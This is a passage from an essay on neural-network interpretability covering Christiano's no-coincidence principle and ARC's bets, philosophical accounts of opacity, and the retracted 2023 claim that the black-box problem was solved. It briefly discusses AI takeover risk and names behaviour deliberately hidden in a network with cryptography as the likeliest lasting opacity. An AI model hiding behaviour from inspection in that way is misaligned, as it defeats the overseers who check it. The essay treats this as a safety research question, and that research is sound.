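In August 2026, Paul Christiano gave the strongest reason to expect that an explanation exists, in *Returning to ARC*. When someone analyses a program and predicts what it will do, the result is often a surprise. For instance, a method for solving random logic puzzles might work 99% of the time when the analysis suggested 1%. Christiano says that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the program well enough for their analysis to agree approximately with the result. The mathematician Timothy Gowers uses the name "no-coincidence principle" for the belief that such surprises have explanations.

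A famous example from number theory is

e^(π√163) = 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…

The chance that an arbitrary number would fall this close to a whole number is about 1 in 670 billion. Mathematicians can explain it. A function that they use to study certain curves takes a whole-number value at a point related to 163, and writing out the function at that point gives

e^(π√163) = 640,320³ + 744 − 196,884/e^(π√163) + far smaller terms.

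The first two terms are whole numbers, and the third, about 0.00000000000075, is the gap. So the explanation accounts for both the near miss and the size of the gap.

A language model that solves hard mathematics problems also succeeds far too often for luck to explain it. Yet if Christiano gives GPT-5.6 randomly generated problems, he can learn how many it will solve only by running it. His first bet, which he thinks is very likely right, is that an explanation still exists, because neural networks differ from other computational systems only in being more complex.

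The historical record is less decisive than it sounds, because mathematicians tend to study surprises that look explicable and remember the ones they explained. It is also a poor guide to how long an explanation will take. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one sentence to state, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it. But Christiano asks for less than a proof. A short counting argument suggests that Fermat's equation rarely has solutions when the powers are large, and such an argument would meet his standard if its predictions were accurate enough.

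Christiano's second and riskier bet is that explaining something is not much harder than finding it. People both found and explained surprising mathematical facts by hand. Training finds much more complicated behaviour automatically, and Christiano hopes that a similar automatic search could find the explanations.

Whether large networks can be explained depends on how the computing needed to explain a network grows with the computing needed to train it. Suppose that explaining a network always takes ten times as many operations as training it. A model that took 10²⁶ operations to train would then need 10²⁷ to explain, which is difficult but conceivable. Now suppose that the number of operations needed to explain a network is the square of the number needed to train it. A tiny network that took a million operations to train would need a trillion, which a computer can do in minutes, but the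 large model would need 10⁵², which is out of reach. A method could therefore succeed on small networks and fail completely on large ones, so researchers have to measure how the computing it needs grows between them.

Christiano gives the second bet a less than even chance of success and ARC only about a 10% chance of full success, but he still thinks the work is worth doing and that people concerned with safety undervalue it. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent of its present level, for example from 20% to 19.6%. This answers the self-fulfilling argument better than optimism would. Someone can think that understanding will probably fail and still work on it because the stakes are high, in which case the argument's first step doesn't lead to its second.

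### Whether people already understand networks

The cognitive scientists Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) reject the debate's starting point, arguing in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* that people already understand these systems. On their account, people know how a network is structured because they built it, and they know what it is for and which mathematical function it is meant to approximate. Nobody can predict everything a network will do, but the same is true of pendulums and databases. Guest and her co-authors regard talk of black boxes as a blunder at best, and say it helps companies sell AI by making it seem mysterious.

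The usual answer relies on the neuroscientist David Marr's view that any system that processes information can be studied at three levels: what the system is for, which algorithm it uses, and what physically carries the algorithm out. The knowledge Guest and colleagues list is about the first and third levels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, agree that people know essentially everything about the third level, but interpretability researchers are looking for the algorithm.

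A player trying to beat a chess program gains little from knowing that it plays chess, or from a record of every instruction the processor executes. Knowing that the program looks only three moves ahead helps a great deal, because the player can then set a trap that takes four. Proofs need the same kind of knowledge, as the seL4 proof did.

The dispute is therefore largely about the word "understand". Guest and colleagues are right that the word has no agreed technical meaning here, and a gap in our knowledge of a network's algorithm is no reason to regard the network as a mysterious mind. But on their definition, people could understand a network completely and still be unable to prove anything useful about it. Their view could also have the same practical effect as pessimism, since nobody needs to fund research into something people already understand.

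### Which kinds of opacity could last

Philosophers have traced opacity to several sources, and some look more permanent than others. Søgaard, in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, considers five common properties of networks: size, continuous values, nonlinear rules, internal numbers with no defined meaning, and training on small batches of data in sequence. He tests each property by adding it to a simple model that people can follow and seeing whether the model becomes opaque. A short list of if-then rules, for instance, is nonlinear but easy to follow.

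Søgaard concludes that only size prevents experts from saying why a model gives the answers it does. If a program judges a film review by counting positive and negative words, anyone can see that four positive words outweighed two negative ones, but nobody can hold thousands of such words in mind at once. He even suggests that no small model is opaque in this way. ARC's unexplained network with 432 weights counts against this suggestion.

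If a network is opaque because of its size, it may well always be opaque to a person working unaided. Developers can sometimes delete 95% of a network's weights with little loss of performance, but a network that started with a million weights would still have 50,000. This limit doesn't apply to software that can use an explanation as large as the network.

Training in batches also prevents anyone from saying how the data produced the final weights. Søgaard finds this problem even in a network with two weights, because their values can depend on the order of millions of examples. If the developers kept no record of that order, they can never recover it. Losing the order needn't matter for a proof about the finished weights, but it would rule out ARC's plan to follow a network's structure as it forms.

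Even a complete record may not make training understandable. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, compare training to complex natural systems. The outcome depends on the data and on how developers choose the starting weights, and each weight's next change depends on all the others. In one experiment they cite, an imperceptible change to a single training image reversed a network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images. Removing this sensitivity would fundamentally change how networks learn, so Stein and Raidl think some opacity may be irreducible. They suspect efforts to reduce it are a "pipe dream" unless developers build interpretable algorithms from the outset. That exception supports the second step of the self-fulfilling argument, that opacity is partly due to the choice of design.

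Dean Ball doubts that such designs could be as powerful. In Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, he compares networks to markets and evolution, which produce order by keeping what works, without a plan. He draws on the scientist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which is that nobody can work out the results of some systems without doing as much computation as the systems themselves. Wolfram thinks that machine learning owes much of its success to such processes, and that requiring it to be understandable would cut it off from them. Ball still expects engineers to make networks fairly, perhaps very, predictable, but not perfectly so.

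Even if he is right, it can be easy to prove something about a system that is hard to predict. Stein and Raidl illustrate sensitivity with a rule that replaces a number x with 4x(1 − x) at each step. Ten steps from 0.51 lead to about 0.530, while ten steps from 0.52 lead to about 0.996. But if x is between 0 and 1, then x(1 − x) is between 0 and ¼, so the next value is also between 0 and 1, and every later value stays in that range. Nobody has found a comparable limit on the harmful behaviour of a language model, but irreducibility alone doesn't show that none exists.

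Networks might also rely on ideas that no person could ever grasp, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts. If these are common and important, interpretability could fail however much money it receives. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the opposite view the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that, given enough time and good tools, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of systems like these, and its weak form is that they can understand most of it. They think their field depends on at least the weak form, but they offer no argument for it and leave the proof to others.

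The weak form might not be enough for a safety guarantee, because the behaviour people couldn't understand might include the dangerous part. But a proof could use alien concepts as long as a checker could confirm each step.

The best candidate for permanent opacity is behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden with cryptography. But that requires a person or a training process to make the network resist inspection. For ordinary networks, nobody has shown that any of these sources of opacity makes a guarantee impossible.

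### The claim that the problem was already solved

People can also neglect research because they think it has succeeded. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president in a statement that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved" the black-box problem, and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. It later repeated the statement to the UK Parliament. Signatories included the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta. A government that believed the statement would have had little reason to fund interpretability or worry about opaque systems.

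Researchers objected strongly. *If Anyone Builds It* recounts that Nanda said almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the claim was false, and that it went beyond any reasonable misinterpretation. In 2024 Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, said it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues, including Nanda and Tegmark, published a long survey of unsolved problems in interpretability.

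Critics also asked how officials and the public had come to think that interpretability was solved, or certain to be. Researchers at Anthropic had been careful to say how much remained to be done, but reports of a striking result can reach more people than the warnings that come with it.

Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz who had made the same claim to the US Senate, later acknowledged that it wasn't true. Carmack said he hadn't proofread the statement and that it was "clearly incorrect", but that he didn't care much about the issue. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, neither the firm nor anyone who signed has contacted either government to correct it.
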